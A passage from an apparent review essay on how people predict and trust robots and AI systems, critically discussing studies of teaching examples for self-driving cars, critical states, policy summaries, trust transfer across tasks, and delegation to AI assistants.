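The first result supports the main hypothesis, that allowing for people's imprecision helps. But exact inference was a weak baseline, since participants who saw its single scene seem to have done worse than those who saw random ones. Huang and colleagues also picked the best of five approximate models after seeing the scores, which biases the comparison in that model's favor. With a Bonferroni correction for the four tests in the table, none of the p-values is below the required 0.0125. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the p-value of 0.049 isn't corrected for multiple tests.

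The groups were also small. The random-scene condition had 28 participants after exclusions, and the two coverage conditions had 53 between them. Huang and colleagues ran these conditions as follow-ups, so they did not randomly assign one pool of participants to all the conditions in the table. The study is reasonable evidence that the choice of examples affects what people predict, but much weaker evidence that this method works better than ordinary exposure to the car.

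### When one example is worse than none

The finding most relevant to new situations is that participants' mistakes depended on which examples they had seen. They tended to be good at recognising when the car would use a strategy if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite strategy in that type of scene, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For example, people who had only seen the car merge in front of others were worse at recognising when it would merge behind than people who had never seen it merge. Huang and colleagues suggest that people assumed the car always used the strategy they had seen in that type of scene.

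The earlier car, which trades time against distance, may brake when gaining 10 extra metres delays it by 4 seconds but merge in front when the delay is 12 seconds, even though its objective is the same. A passenger who has seen only the first scene and concludes "this car brakes at merges" mistakes one result of that trade-off for a general rule, and will be wrong about the second scene.

Her forecast can still get worse even if she reasons carefully. Suppose she thinks any value between 0 and 2 seconds per metre is equally likely. Before seeing anything, she puts the chance that the car will merge in front in the second scene at 60%. Seeing it brake in the first scene rules out values below 0.4, and the chance drops to 50%. Her inference is correct, but it moves her forecast in the wrong direction. Someone who treats braking as a habit would lower the chance much further, to near 0%. So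 a drop in accuracy after a one-sided example doesn't prove that people think in terms of habits, because cautious inference from too little evidence can also cause one.

To measure the pattern, Huang and colleagues counted the "helpful" examples for each test scene. The count was the number of examples a person had seen of the strategy in that scene or, if they had seen none, minus the number of examples of the opposite strategy. It correlated strongly with the scores (r = 0.83), but a high correlation was to be expected because the researchers devised the measure after noticing the pattern in the same data.

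The follow-up with coverage is a fairer test because it guaranteed people an example of each strategy. Huang and colleagues report a suggestive overall benefit of coverage (p = 0.07), but the statistic they give, F(1,107) = 1.82, would produce a p of about 0.18. A t value of 1.82 would produce 0.07, so they may have mislabelled the statistic.

The habit explanation has a counterpart in imitation learning, a machine-learning method in which a program copies what an agent did in similar states without inferring the agent's goal. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* proposes this as an alternative account of how people extrapolate. In its simulations of a grid world, the video game Pac-Man and HIV treatment, a simulated learner reconstructed an agent's policy most accurately from examples selected for the way that learner reasons. In the grid world, no selection method worked well when the learner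 reasoned differently from the way the method assumed. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, added an experiment with people and concluded that people reason in different ways in different contexts. Examples chosen for passengers who infer a car's objectives may therefore mislead passengers who expect the car to repeat what it did in similar situations.

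More recent evidence suggests that many people do reason about objectives when the task encourages it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 online participants how two robots behave in small grid worlds. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package while avoiding mud and using recharge stations. Coloured shapes represented the mud and stations so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about either. After watching demonstrations, participants drew the path they expected the robot to take in new grids.

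Narayan asked 25 of the participants to explain their answers in writing. Fifteen mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs, and two mostly referred back to earlier demonstrations. The fifteen tended to predict best, both immediately and a day later. Because only two people focused on the demonstrations, the comparison can't show much about imitation. And as Narayan notes, people who are good at such tasks may simply be inclined to think about rewards.

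People who think about the objective can also get its weights wrong. In an earlier study with the same lessons, participants often sent the taxi through mud when it should have gone around. They apparently understood that mud carried a penalty, but thought it was less than twice the penalty for a step. Narayan's participants did much worse with the second robot, which could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for each step, and Narayan attributes this to closer trade-offs between its penalties. A rough idea of the objective is enough to predict a robot's choice when one option is clearly better, but not when two are nearly equal.

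Narayan hoped that correcting wrong paths or explaining their reasoning would help people learn, but neither exercise made a significant difference to their predictions. The groups that did these exercises improved slightly by the next day, while the control group got slightly worse. However, only 30 people returned, and the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

### People predict in broad strokes

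Huang and colleagues suspected that people may first decide which strategy the car will follow and then predict its exact trajectory. In a 2019 journal version of the paper, they again concluded that their original models did not fully capture how people extrapolate, and they proposed a stronger model.

In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues at Virginia Tech and the University of Virginia argue that a driver beside a self-driving car recognises a pattern in its behaviour, such as merging or staying in lane. On their account, the driver expects movements that roughly fit the pattern and doesn't forecast the car's steering angle and acceleration. They want robots to estimate what people expect of them, so that a car about to merge could detect that the driver beside it expects it to stay in its lane.

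Their program takes a recording of the human's and the robot's recent movements and compresses it into one of a small number of codes. Three channels with two possible values each, for instance, allow only eight codes. Since the program has to reconstruct the robot's movements from the code and the current positions, it learns to use different codes for different patterns of behaviour. Trained on 2,000 simulated highway interactions, it produced codes that seem to correspond to merging left, merging right and going straight. Given a code and a position, it estimates which direction a person would expect the robot to move in.

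Parekh and colleagues tested this online with 22 people from the two universities. In each trial, participants watched four complete interactions and a short piece of a fifth, then predicted the robot's next three moves from several starting positions. The researchers compared these predictions with the output of the program and of a standard alternative, which keeps finer distinctions by compressing the same recordings into continuous numbers. The program with the coarse codes matched participants' predictions more closely, both on the highway and on an obstacle course (p < 0.01).

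This is only indirect evidence that people predict in broad patterns, because the experiment measured how well a program predicted people, not how well people predicted the robot. The two programs also differ in how they learn, so some of the advantage may come from that difference rather than from coarseness. In Huang and colleagues' driving study, the model in which people notice only the strategy did no better than the one in which they notice physical distance, and if anything did worse. People may well see the difference between a close pass and a wide one in finished trajectories but not predict which will occur.

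A broad prediction is enough for some purposes. A passenger who expects braking won't be frightened by it, whether the car slows by 20 or 25 km/h. A cyclist deciding whether there is room beside the car needs a more precise prediction. Broad categories also make one-sided examples more dangerous. If a person remembers only that the car "merges in front", she loses the details of the gap and the other car's speed, and she would need those to predict when the car will do the opposite.

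*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) bases a practical proposal on the same doubt about precise models. People rarely have an explicit cost function in mind, and they can form expectations about a robot without reproducing its calculations. The paper proposes asking people to demonstrate or endorse the motion they would choose for a known goal in a given situation, then fitting a probability distribution to their answers. A robot could use this distribution to estimate how surprising its planned motion would be. It could then become easier to predict by moving more as people already expect, instead of by teaching them its objective.

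### Critical states

The teaching program in the driving study needed to know the car's true weights. A neural network that has learned to drive by trial and error may have no such weights that anyone can read. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) proposed showing people how such a network acts in the few situations where its choice matters most. Drifting slightly left or right makes little difference on an empty highway, but when the car in front slams on its brakes, almost any action except slowing down ends badly.

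The formal definition uses the action value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards. Reinforcement learning programs often learn an estimate of this quantity alongside the policy. A state is critical if the best action is better than the average action by more than a threshold t:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a) > t.

A second definition of a critical state uses only the policy, and applies when the policy chooses its actions at random. A state is critical if the entropy of that choice, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions, is below a threshold. This makes sense only if the policy acts randomly when the choice of action doesn't matter, so Huang and colleagues used a training method that rewards randomness as well as success. They found the definition based on action values more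 reliable in practice.

A critical state can be informative even when the robot does the right thing in it. In one of the paper's examples, a car treats stopping as critical at red lights, for pedestrians on a crosswalk, and at an empty crosswalk. One potential passenger sees the last item as a sign of poor understanding and declines to ride. Another accepts the ride but notices that the list doesn't include pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. She has never seen the car in that situation, but she predicts from the omission that it might fail there, and prepares to take over if such a pedestrian appears.

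Huang and colleagues first tested whether people notice such gaps with 72 online participants and the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Each person saw a hand-made set of critical states or, in a baseline group, only the statement that the policy wins 95% of its games. When the set showed the paddle making a wrong move, people trusted the policy much less than when everything in the set was correct. When the set left out an important state or included an unimportant one, their trust ratings did not fall significantly. They tended to take control more often at the two truly critical moments, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

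The main experiment used two driving policies from the same training method, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. Their overall crash rates were nearly the same, at one per 700 time steps for the first and one per 640 for the second. But the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic scenes that the other handled. A passenger who knew only the crash rates would have had little reason to expect this.

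Sixty online participants saw both policies, either in ten critical states each, in random states, or in a continuous one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine new scenes, seven of them critical. Those who had seen critical states rated themselves significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy (p = 0.001), while the other two groups made no such distinction. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

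Participants who saw critical states were also less likely to take control from either car. The method therefore helped people tell the two cars apart, but it also made them rely more on the worse one than other ways of introducing it did. Whether the benefit outweighs the added reliance depends on where people let the worse car continue. The main statistical test doesn't show this, because it combined all seven critical scenes, including the ones the worse car could not handle. The experiment also asked people when they would intervene, which requires some expectation of failure but not a prediction of what the car will do.

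### Policy summaries

Dan Amir and Ofra Amir developed a similar idea at about the same time. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, compare the problem to scouting athletes. Nobody watches every minute a player has ever played, so agencies prepare short videos of the important moments. Their algorithm does this for a computer agent, except that it is supposed to include important failures as well. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best action and the worst:

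I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The HIGHLIGHTS measure differs slightly from the one used for critical states, but the difference can matter. Suppose four actions have values of 10, 9, 9 and 0. The HIGHLIGHTS measure is 10, because one action would be a disaster. The critical-state measure, the gap between the best action and the average, is only 3, because most choices are fine. If the values are 10, 1, 1 and 0, the HIGHLIGHTS measure is still 10 but the critical-state measure rises to 7. Critical states are therefore situations in which few actions work, while HIGHLIGHTS also includes situations in which the agent only has to avoid one bad action. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may not suit settings with many possible actions, where nearly always at least one is terrible and the agent would never consider it.

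Researchers tested the HIGHLIGHTS method on three agents that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty online participants watched short clips of two agents at a time, without seeing their scores, and chose which one should play for them. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct choice. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

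The opening clips were most misleading when the difference in skill was greatest. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people interpreted this as recklessness. One participant wrote that the agent "made some risky turns which will end his play". They had not seen it escape the ghosts or eat them later in the game. Like the participants who watched a car merge only one way, they seem to have generalised from a sample of behaviour that was real but unrepresentative.

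A second experiment, with 48 people, tested a version that avoids filling the summary with similar scenes. This helped most with the hardest comparison, between the agents that had trained for 200 and 400 games. The change is easy to make and resembles the coverage that Huang and colleagues added to their driving examples.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they picked the better agent more often after watching the original HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random ones, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think they have seen enough because they don't know what it leaves out. A passenger's feeling that she now understands a car would be unreliable for the same reason.

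Choosing the better of two agents is also easier than predicting what either will do. A viewer can tell that one agent is better at catching ghosts without knowing which way it will turn at the next junction. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos, uses another indirect measure. Participants had to match a summary to the right agent out of three, including one that behaved randomly and one that was short-sighted. A person can do this by recognising a style of behaviour, without predicting any particular action.

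Summaries can also hide important differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the states ranked most important, so their HIGHLIGHTS summaries look similar even if one agent is far more capable overall. The paper proposes selecting states where the agents disagree. For groups of robots, summarising each one separately may not be enough, because the most likely sequence of tasks for each robot alone may not match what the robots do together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about how several agents would coordinate. They did better with a summary of the joint behaviour than with one that showed each agent's most likely task sequence side by side.

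### From simulated cars to real robot arms

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations and online participants. In a simulation, researchers can calculate what a car with a given objective will do in a new scene, so they can check people's predictions against the right answer. They can also change only the examples that people see first, which makes these studies useful for comparing two ways of introducing a robot. The studies are much less useful for estimating how accurately a passenger would predict what a real car will do.

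Participants in the driving study saw one other vehicle and chose from four ready-made trajectories, which Huang and colleagues had screened so that they wouldn't look too similar. A passenger in traffic has to think of the possibilities herself, often within seconds. But she has more reason to pay attention than an online worker, and 30 of the 191 people in the study couldn't name the car's two goals. We can't tell from the study whether real passengers would predict better or worse. The car also always acted optimally for its objective, while real robots drop things and misjudge distances.

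*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real conditions by using recordings of real robot arms controlled by learned policies. One of these policies was OpenVLA, a general-purpose model that turns written instructions and camera images into movements. The 16 tasks were mostly kitchen chores, such as closing an oven door or moving a carrot from a sink to a plate, and the robots succeeded about 66% of the time on average.

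Sheidlower and colleagues recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. For each task, participants saw a still image and up to four kinds of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts about a similar task it had already attempted. They rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing, with the outcomes drawn in proportion to its real success rate.

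Only the estimated success rate made people significantly better at predicting the outcome. With it they were right 61.9% of the time, but someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66% of the time. This low accuracy is partly due to how predictions were measured. Sheidlower and colleagues didn't ask for a direct prediction, so they counted agreement that the robot would succeed as predicting success and every other answer, including "neutral", as predicting failure. Some people may also have wanted too high an estimate before they would predict success. One participant said that an estimate below 70% "felt iffy", and anyone who used 70% as a cut-off would predict failure on a task that the robot completes 60% of the time.

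The estimates were also more accurate than a real robot could give. Sheidlower and colleagues took the success rates from earlier tests and presented them as the robot's own estimates. A robot facing a task for the first time would have to estimate its success rate without such tests, and could be wrong.

Seeing the robot's record on a similar task did not significantly improve people's predictions, though 84% of participants called this kind of information useful. People felt more comfortable with the robot when that record was good and the estimate for the task itself was high. Descriptions of likely failures didn't significantly improve predictions either, though most people valued them too. Such descriptions may still help in ways that a test of predicting success or failure doesn't measure. For example, someone who knows that a robot tends to drop things can be ready to catch a vase,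 even if she can't predict whether it will fall this time.

In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. The arm sometimes dropped the cans or pushed them into the shelf. The participants also rated all four kinds of information as useful. Watching in person seems to have made the consequences of failure more vivid, and one participant worried about a can landing on a ceramic floor. But the researchers asked what people would want to know and didn't test their predictions, so the study can't show whether seeing a robot in person helps people predict what it will do.

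Nineteen of the online participants said that their use of a robot's record on another task depended on how similar the two tasks were. Judging that similarity is hard even for specialists. Sheidlower and colleagues tried comparing the task descriptions by computer and asking language models, but found people more consistent. Three members of their lab therefore watched the videos, matched the tasks by the skills they seemed to require, and discussed the cases where they disagreed.

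## Delegation experiments: how trust carries over to a different task

Specialists find it hard to judge how similar two robot tasks are, but anyone who gives a robot an unfamiliar job has to make that judgement. A person whose household robot has picked up a soda bottle without trouble may expect it to manage a glass, but may be less sure that it can follow her through a crowded living room. Researchers have studied these expectations by showing people how a system does at one task and then asking whether they would trust it with another.

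### Household chores and driving manoeuvres

In *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks*, Soh, Shu and colleagues (2018) recruited 32 people through a university campus and ran the same experiment in two domains. In the household domain, participants watched a Fetch, a mobile research robot with one arm, do chores in a lab that resembled a studio flat. In the driving domain, they wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car. The researchers studied how trust transferred between kinds of task within each domain, such as from picking up objects to moving around a room, or from parking to getting through a junction. They didn't test whether trust in the household robot carried over to the car.

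Each domain had 12 tasks. Participants first sorted them into four equal groups by kind and by how difficult they seemed, so each person decided which tasks were similar. They then watched the robot attempt two tasks from one group. Soh and colleagues had programmed it to either succeed at both or fail at both. They kept the failures mild so that people wouldn't dismiss the robot completely. For example, the arm missed the object, or the car stopped too far ahead of the parking space.

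Before and after watching, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do three other tasks. One was from the group they had watched, one was the same kind of task but differed in difficulty, and one was a different kind of task but equally difficult. The "trust distance" between two tasks is the gap between their ratings, so someone who gives 6 to the plastic cup and 5 to the glass has a trust distance of 1.

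In the household domain, the average distance was 0.28 between tasks of the same kind and 1.78 between tasks of different kinds. The driving results showed a similar, statistically significant difference. What people had watched also changed their trust more for tasks of the same kind, though it slightly changed their trust for the other kind too. One participant who had seen failures distrusted the robot with a task because it was "highly similar to the last two failed tasks".

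Trust also carried over more easily from hard tasks to easy ones than the other way round. Among people who saw the car succeed, the average distance was 1.25 when the new task seemed easier than the one they had watched and 2.43 when it seemed harder. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household robot, but their printed figures, 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, show the opposite, probably because they swapped the two numbers. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but that result was not statistically significant.

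These comparisons of difficulty come from about half of a small sample, since the other half saw only failures. The sorting exercise may also have exaggerated the differences between kinds of task, because people who had just put "pick up a lemon" and "go to the door" in separate groups may have felt they ought to rate them differently.

Participants also filled in Muir's questionnaire about their overall trust in the robot. Their scores correlated very closely (0.93 to 0.94) with their trust in it on tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those they had watched, but only moderately (0.5 to 0.6) with their trust in it on tasks of a different kind. Overall trust therefore accounts for nearly 90% of the differences between people in trust on similar tasks, but only roughly a quarter to a third on different kinds of task.

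### A trust level for every task

A single trust variable needs an added rule before it can cover new tasks, and Soh and colleagues propose one. They treat trust as a function that assigns a level to every task, and they place the tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. In one version, the similarity of two tasks at distance d is

k = e^(−d²).

When a person watches a robot succeed at one task, the quantity behind her trust in it for another task rises by a fraction k of the rise for the task she watched. The fraction is 78% when the distance between the tasks is 0.5, and about 2% when the distance is 2. Because the distance between a hard task and an easy one is the same in both directions, this rule can't explain why trust carries over better in one direction. The researchers therefore let that quantity start lower for tasks that people expect to be difficult.

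The researchers tested each model by hiding all the ratings for one task, fitting the model to the rest, and predicting the hidden ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model was off by 0.16 on average in both domains. A model with one overall trust level was off by 0.20 in the household domain and 0.22 in the driving domain. The best model updated trust by Bayes' theorem and then applied a learned correction, which suggests that participants' trust did not follow Bayes' theorem exactly.

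The models measured the similarity between tasks using the words in their descriptions, which could cause bad errors. Soh and colleagues described to one model a robot that had navigated around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon. The model predicted a trust of 0.61 for picking up a banana, which seems sensible, and 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon". People wouldn't make that mistake, but they too can only use the similarities they notice. A robot's camera may register a plastic cup and a glass as very different objects even if a person sees two cups.

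Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, found no regular pattern of transfer. They ran three experiments on how a robot's performance in one environment affects people's predictions about related and unrelated tasks in another, but people's judgements of the robots' capabilities varied too much to give a systematic result. They conclude that transfer seems to depend only on the individual's background and judgement, not on properties of the task or environment.

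The two sets of findings may be compatible. Soh and colleagues used each participant's own grouping of tasks, so participants could disagree about which tasks were alike and still each show more transfer between tasks they considered similar. If researchers decide in advance which tasks are related, the same disagreements could make the transfer look random. On this reading, people do generalise by similarity, but an engineer can't work out what people will expect just by comparing the tasks.

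### A drone's ability and its appetite for risk

Soh and colleagues studied trust in what a robot can do, and wrote that future work should also examine trust in its intentions. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, examined this with a larger sample and asked people to make actual delegation decisions. They recruited 400 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk to play a drone game for points. Everyone played with the same software, but half were told that they were working with a robot, and half that another player would steer the drone.

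In every scenario, the drone had to go to one of two locations. Participants said which location they would choose, which they thought the drone would choose, and whether they expected it to succeed. They then either let it decide or gave up some points to take control. The first task was to search for targets, and the locations differed in weather and number of targets. Participants learned about the drone during this task by seeing the outcomes of five scenarios.

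Each participant met one of four drones, which combined high or low capability with a high or low appetite for risk. Capability was the drone's chance of success in each kind of weather:

| Weather | Capable drone succeeds | Weak drone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

Appetite for risk was part of the drone's objective. The drone chose the location with the highest expected utility, where the utility of x points was

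U(x) = (1 − e^(−αx)) / α,

with α = 0.8 for cautious drones and α = −0.2 for bold ones. Suppose a capable drone can fly to a clear location for 2 points or into a thunderstorm for 5. For the cautious drone, the utilities are about 1.00 for the clear location and 0.66 × 1.23 = 0.81 for the storm, so it takes the safe 2 points. For the bold drone, they are about 2.5 and 5.7, so it flies into the storm. The two drones are equally able to handle the storm but will make different choices.

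Participants could tell the drones apart to some extent. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the capable drones' capability at 0.52 on average and the weak drones' at 0.29. They rated the bold drones' appetite for risk at 0.66 and the cautious drones' at 0.42. They may not have learned all of this by watching. In the version with a human player, an example screen printed by Xie and colleagues also showed participants that the other player had an 80% chance of choosing location A.

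### Why the cautious, weak drone was hard to identify

At the end of the survey, participants chose which of the four types they had been working with. Among those who believed they had worked with a robot, 70% correctly identified the bold, weak drone, but only 52.5% identified the cautious, weak one, and 22.5% mistook it for the cautious, capable drone. Among those who thought a human was steering, only 25% identified the cautious, weak drone, the rate expected from random guessing, and 52.5% mistook it for the cautious, capable one.

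Xie and colleagues suggest two reasons. Each participant met only one drone and so had nothing to compare it with, and a cautious drone succeeds more often because it picks safe options. The table of success rates shows how much the second reason matters. In clear weather, the weak drone's success rate is 34 percentage points below the capable one's. In rain, the gap is 83 points, and a single success would prove that the drone isn't weak. People rarely get to see this larger difference with a drone that prefers clear weather.

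The passenger in the three-car example had a similar problem, because she couldn't tell a defensive car from an incapable one by watching both brake. Here, the drone's objective also determines what evidence of its capability people see. A cautious system can therefore build a better record than its capability justifies, and people who don't allow for its caution will overestimate what it can do when no safe option is available.

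### What carried over from searching to mapping and fire-fighting

After the search task, participants met the same drone in two new tasks, with three scenarios each. Mapping used the same capability as searching, taking photographs in various weather conditions, but had a different objective. The weather was the same at both locations, and the choice was between a map that covered more ground and one that was more accurate. Fire-fighting required a new capability, dropping water or chemicals on fires of different intensities, but the choice was again between safer and riskier locations.

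If people keep separate ideas of capability and objective, their capability ratings should change less from searching to mapping, and their ratings of the drone's appetite for risk should change less from searching to fire-fighting. Xie and colleagues measured the change in each rating, so a smaller number means more transfer:

| Rating | Change from searching to mapping | Change from searching to fire-fighting |
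|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Intention | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Both differences are statistically significant and in the expected direction. However, Xie and colleagues write that inferred intention transferred more to mapping, which contradicts their own measure. The change was smaller for fire-fighting, so inferred intention transferred more to that task, as they had predicted. Ratings of overall trust did not differ significantly between the two new tasks, so a researcher who had asked only about overall trust would have missed the pattern.

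The evidence for separate transfer is modest. The two capability figures differ by only 0.03. The researchers also adapted their questions to each task, so the larger change in the intention rating for mapping may partly reflect a different question.

### From trust to delegation

Xie and colleagues then analysed how the ratings related to overall trust among the 200 people who believed they were working with a robot. In their regression, the coefficient was 0.42 for capability and 0.18 for appetite for risk, so a drone rated 10 points higher out of 100 for capability was trusted about 4 points more, and one rated 10 points higher for appetite for risk was trusted about 2 points more. Participants gave all these ratings together, so part of the association may come from some people rating everything generously.

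In decisions to delegate, however, the effect of the drone's appetite for risk depended on which location the participant preferred. Its coefficient was −1.80 among people who preferred the safer location and 2.19 among those who preferred the riskier one (an interaction of 3.99). The following table shows the chance of delegating to a drone with a capability rating of 0.5, calculated from the published coefficients and ignoring differences between individuals and scenarios.

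| Participant prefers | Drone seems cautious (0.2) | Drone seems bold (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer location | 81% | 60% |
| Riskier location | 48% | 77% |

People were more willing to delegate to a drone that seemed to share their own attitude to risk. Raising the drone's capability rating from 0.2 to 0.8 would multiply the odds of delegation by about 1.8. Moving its perceived attitude to risk the same distance towards the participant's own would multiply them by about 3 or 4. Capability had more influence than a shared attitude to risk on how much people said they trusted the drone.

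This helps explain why overall trust predicted delegation poorly. If a participant rates one drone 0.80 for capability and 0.20 for appetite for risk, and another 0.60 and 0.67, the regression for trust gives both drones a score of about 0.58. But if she prefers the safer location, the regression for delegation gives an 85% chance that she lets the first drone decide and a 67% chance for the second.

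Xie and colleagues compared the models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits the data and adds a penalty for every extra term. The model with overall trust alone scored 82 points higher, and so worse, than the full model, a very large difference by the usual standards. However, the trust-only model also left out the participant's own preference, which is not a fact about the drone. A model with both trust and preference would have been a fairer comparison and might have come closer to the full model.

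When participants were told that a human was steering, they reported significantly more trust in the supposed human and thought its decisions were more like their own, but they were not significantly more likely to let it decide.

The regressions combine all three tasks, including the search task in which people were still learning about the drone, so they don't isolate how people delegated on new tasks. Because participants never saw outcomes in mapping or fire-fighting, the researchers did not give the drone any capability or decision rule for those tasks, and there is no way to tell whether a participant who let it fight fires made a good decision. The results show which beliefs people used when they delegated, but not whether using them improved their decisions.

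### One AI assistant, three kinds of work

In the most recent of these experiments, the system did have a known accuracy in every task. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 American adults work with what they presented as a single AI assistant. Participants checked sentences for grammatical errors, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, in random order. For each of the ten questions in a task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it, which gave 7,200 decisions in total.

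The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were correct in grammar, 60% in travel planning and 90% in the picture questions. After each question, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

People carried some of their belief about the AI from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next, or about 4 points higher in a simpler statistical model. Participants seemed to know little about how hard each kind of task was for the AI. Among people who had ended the previous task with the same belief, average starting beliefs for the three tasks differed by at most 3 points, though the AI's actual accuracy varied by 60 points.

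The correlation between beliefs doesn't prove that experience in one task changed people's expectations in the next, because some people may think well of AI throughout. Before seeing any answers, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation expected the AI's accuracy to be about 8 points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared participants only with themselves, the carry-over fell to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison had only two observations per person, and it tends to underestimate carry-over because someone who happens to start the second task with a high belief will usually end it with a high belief too.

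The random order of the tasks provides better evidence, because it rules out general optimism about AI as an explanation. Each additional 10 points in the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task raised people's starting belief on the next task by 0.9 points. The AI was 60 points more accurate on the picture questions than on grammar, so people who came from the picture questions started about 5 points higher. Experience did carry over, but the effect was small.

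### The Bayesian benchmark

Part of the reason for the small effect is that people changed their beliefs slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian who treats her starting belief as if it came from n₀ earlier answers. If her current belief is m, then her t-th observed answer from the AI should change it by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t),

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. To estimate n₀, the researchers asked participants at the start of each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one.

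Suppose a participant starts the grammar task believing the AI has a 60% chance of answering correctly. She says she would raise this to 64% after a correct answer and lower it to 54% after a wrong one. Both replies imply that n₀ is 9, meaning her starting belief counts as much as nine answers, because the rise is 0.40/10 and the fall is 0.60/10. If the AI then gets 3 of 10 sentences right, the combined evidence is worth 19 answers, of which 5.4 + 3 = 8.4 were correct. Her belief should now be 8.4/19, or about 44%, which is still well above the true 30% because of the weight of her starting belief.

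On average, participants changed their beliefs by only 0.52 times the Bayesian amount. At this rate, the participant in the example would end at about 52%. Psychologists call this pattern conservatism. The benchmark is lenient because it is based on participants' own answers to the hypothetical questions. But people may answer such questions carelessly, and random errors in their answers could make the measured rate lower than the true one. The main estimate also uses only 3,430 of the updates, because many participants' hypothetical answers failed consistency checks. With looser checks, the rate was 0.47 to 0.49.

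Beliefs about the AI and confidence in one's own ability both then influenced delegation. With the other held constant, a belief about the AI 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and 10 more points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Biswas and colleagues write in their introduction that self-confidence had no effect once they controlled for beliefs, but their results show a clear one. A person who expects the AI to do well may therefore still keep a task because she expects to do well herself.

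### When carrying a belief over is a mistake

Biswas and colleagues treat it as rational to reset trust completely between tasks. That would be right if an assistant's accuracy at one task didn't help predict its accuracy at another, but some carry-over is correct if assistants that are good at answering questions about pictures also tend to be good at grammar.

Suppose AI assistants average 60% at both tasks, with an equal spread, and a user learns that hers gets 90% of the picture questions right. If accuracy at the two tasks is uncorrelated across assistants, her best estimate for grammar is 60%. If the correlation is 0.3, it is 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 69%, and if the correlation is 0.8, it is 84%. The 3 to 4 points of carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found would be about right for a correlation between 0.3 and 0.4. Their participants could not have known that the researchers had set the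 accuracies separately for each task.

The participants' larger error was to start every task with nearly the same belief. A user who knows that grammar is unusually hard for AI systems can expect lower accuracy there, even from an assistant that has done well at everything else. In the calculation, she would replace the 60% average with a lower figure for grammar. Carrying over her good impression would then do much less harm, because it would only adjust an expectation that already fits the task.

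Whether a belief about a robot should carry over to a new task depends on which parts of the robot's inner state both tasks share. A drone's record in bad weather helps predict how well it will map, since it will again take photographs in bad weather, but says little about how well it will drop water on a fire. Its risk tolerance helps predict its choices at a fire, provided that it has the same objective there. A person who remembers only that the drone searched well can't tell which beliefs carry over, so she will probably trust it too much or too little in at least one of the new tasks.

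Inferring success at an easy task from success at a hard one, as participants did with the simulated car, is sound if the task people consider harder is also harder for the car. An empty roundabout could be harder than a busy one for a car that positions itself by following the vehicle in front, even though someone who has seen it handle the busy one may reasonably expect it to handle the empty one. The drone and household experiments couldn't detect such mistakes because the researchers never compared participants' expectations with a real system's performance on the second task. A large survey on language models does make this comparison.

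People also carry beliefs from one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite 2024 work by Benjamin Richardson and two co-authors, who found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Whether this is a mistake again depends on what the systems have in common. Two writing assistants built on the same language model probably share many weaknesses, so an error by one is a good reason to check the other, but a much weaker reason to distrust software that parks a car.

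## Survey evidence: what people infer from one answer by a language model

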